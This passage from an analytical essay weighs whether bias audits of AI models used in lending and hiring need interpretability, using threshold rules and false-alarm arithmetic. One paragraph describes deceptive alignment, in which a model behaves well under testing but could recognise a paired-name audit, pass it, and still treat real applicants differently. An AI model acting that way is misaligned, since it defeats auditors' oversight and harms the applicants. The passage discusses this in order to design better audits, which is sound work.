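Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar position in interpretability, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others. On this pragmatic view, researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edits fit this approach because they closed gaps on real resumes without a full explanation of how the gaps arose.

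The threshold rule changes too when the bank has measured an edit's effect directly. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider diseases that doctors define by the very event they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot. Using the chance of the disease and the benefit of preventing it would then count the event twice. They treat the diagnosis as certain and recommend treatment when the risk of the event exceeds

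$$\frac{\text{harm of treatment}}{\text{share of events that treatment prevents}}.$$

In the loan model, the edit recovers half of the lost approvals. If it also causes 10 equally serious errors per 1,000 applications, the edit is worth making when the gap exceeds $10/0.5=20$ approvals per 1,000. The gap is 60, so the bank should make the edit. This calculation does not depend on $p$.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. With a correct diagnosis, the bank would know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect.

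For instance, F might respond to rare surnames instead of race. If most of the Black-associated surnames in both audits are rare, the audits can't show which one F responds to. But if F responds to rarity, the edit won't help an applicant with a common surname whose application mentions a Black student association. The bank could discover this now by testing such applications, or later from the people it turns down. Similarly, someone building a second nickel refinery wouldn't have known which of the changes at the first to copy.

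This reply is persuasive about prediction, but it doesn't show that the bank must diagnose the problem before it acts. A diagnosis can also be wrong, and one that predicts no failures is no more useful than a successful audit. The bank can also repeat the paired-name audit every month and whenever it changes the prompt, so that if the edit stops working, the failure affects at most a month of decisions.

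So the bank can reasonably use a reversible edit without a diagnosis as long as it keeps auditing the results. It needs a diagnosis when it can't easily undo the action, when it can't test under the new conditions before people depend on the results, or when it wants to tell others why the gap arose.

### If outputs are fair, should auditors look inside?

The opposite case is a model that passes its output audit but contains a race-linked direction, like Gemma in the mortgage study. Some would say the auditor should not investigate further, because applicants receive only the model's decisions. A model trained on ordinary text will almost certainly represent race somewhere, so if auditors treated every such feature as a defect, almost no model would pass. Deleting the features could also make a fair model worse.

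False alarms would also be common. Suppose that 5% of models with fair audit results have a feature that would produce a gap in ordinary use, and that an internal test flags 80% of these models and 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 models with fair audit results, the test would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190. Only about 17% of its alarms would be right, which is far too low to justify withdrawing a model.

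A finding that a model is fair covers only the conditions the auditor tested. IARC requires several good studies covering the full range of human exposure before it concludes that the evidence suggests an agent does not cause cancer. Even then, it limits the conclusion to the populations and conditions studied and never rules out a very small risk. By that standard, an audit with one prompt and one kind of loan supports only a narrow conclusion. In the mortgage study, searching for new prompts was enough to create a large gap.

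Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. A model that could recognise a paired-name audit might pass it and still treat real applicants differently. More paired-name audits wouldn't reveal this, but an internal test might. However, they also list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding of a model among the risks of interpretability. For example, an auditor could miss a race feature and wrongly conclude that the model has none.

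Given the false-alarm figures for internal tests, a 17% chance of a hidden problem is enough to justify another audit, which costs little, but not enough to justify withdrawing a model. The auditor can look for realistic applications that push the race-linked feature towards the ends of its natural range, then compare the model's decisions on them under both sets of names. If a gap appears, she has evidence of bias in actual decisions. If none does, the fair result now covers a wider range of applications.

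An experiment could show whether internal tests are worth the extra work. Researchers would record which models with fair audit results the internal tests flag, then audit all the models again with new prompts. If gaps appear no more often in the flagged models than in the others, auditors would do better to put the same effort into testing a wider range of prompts.
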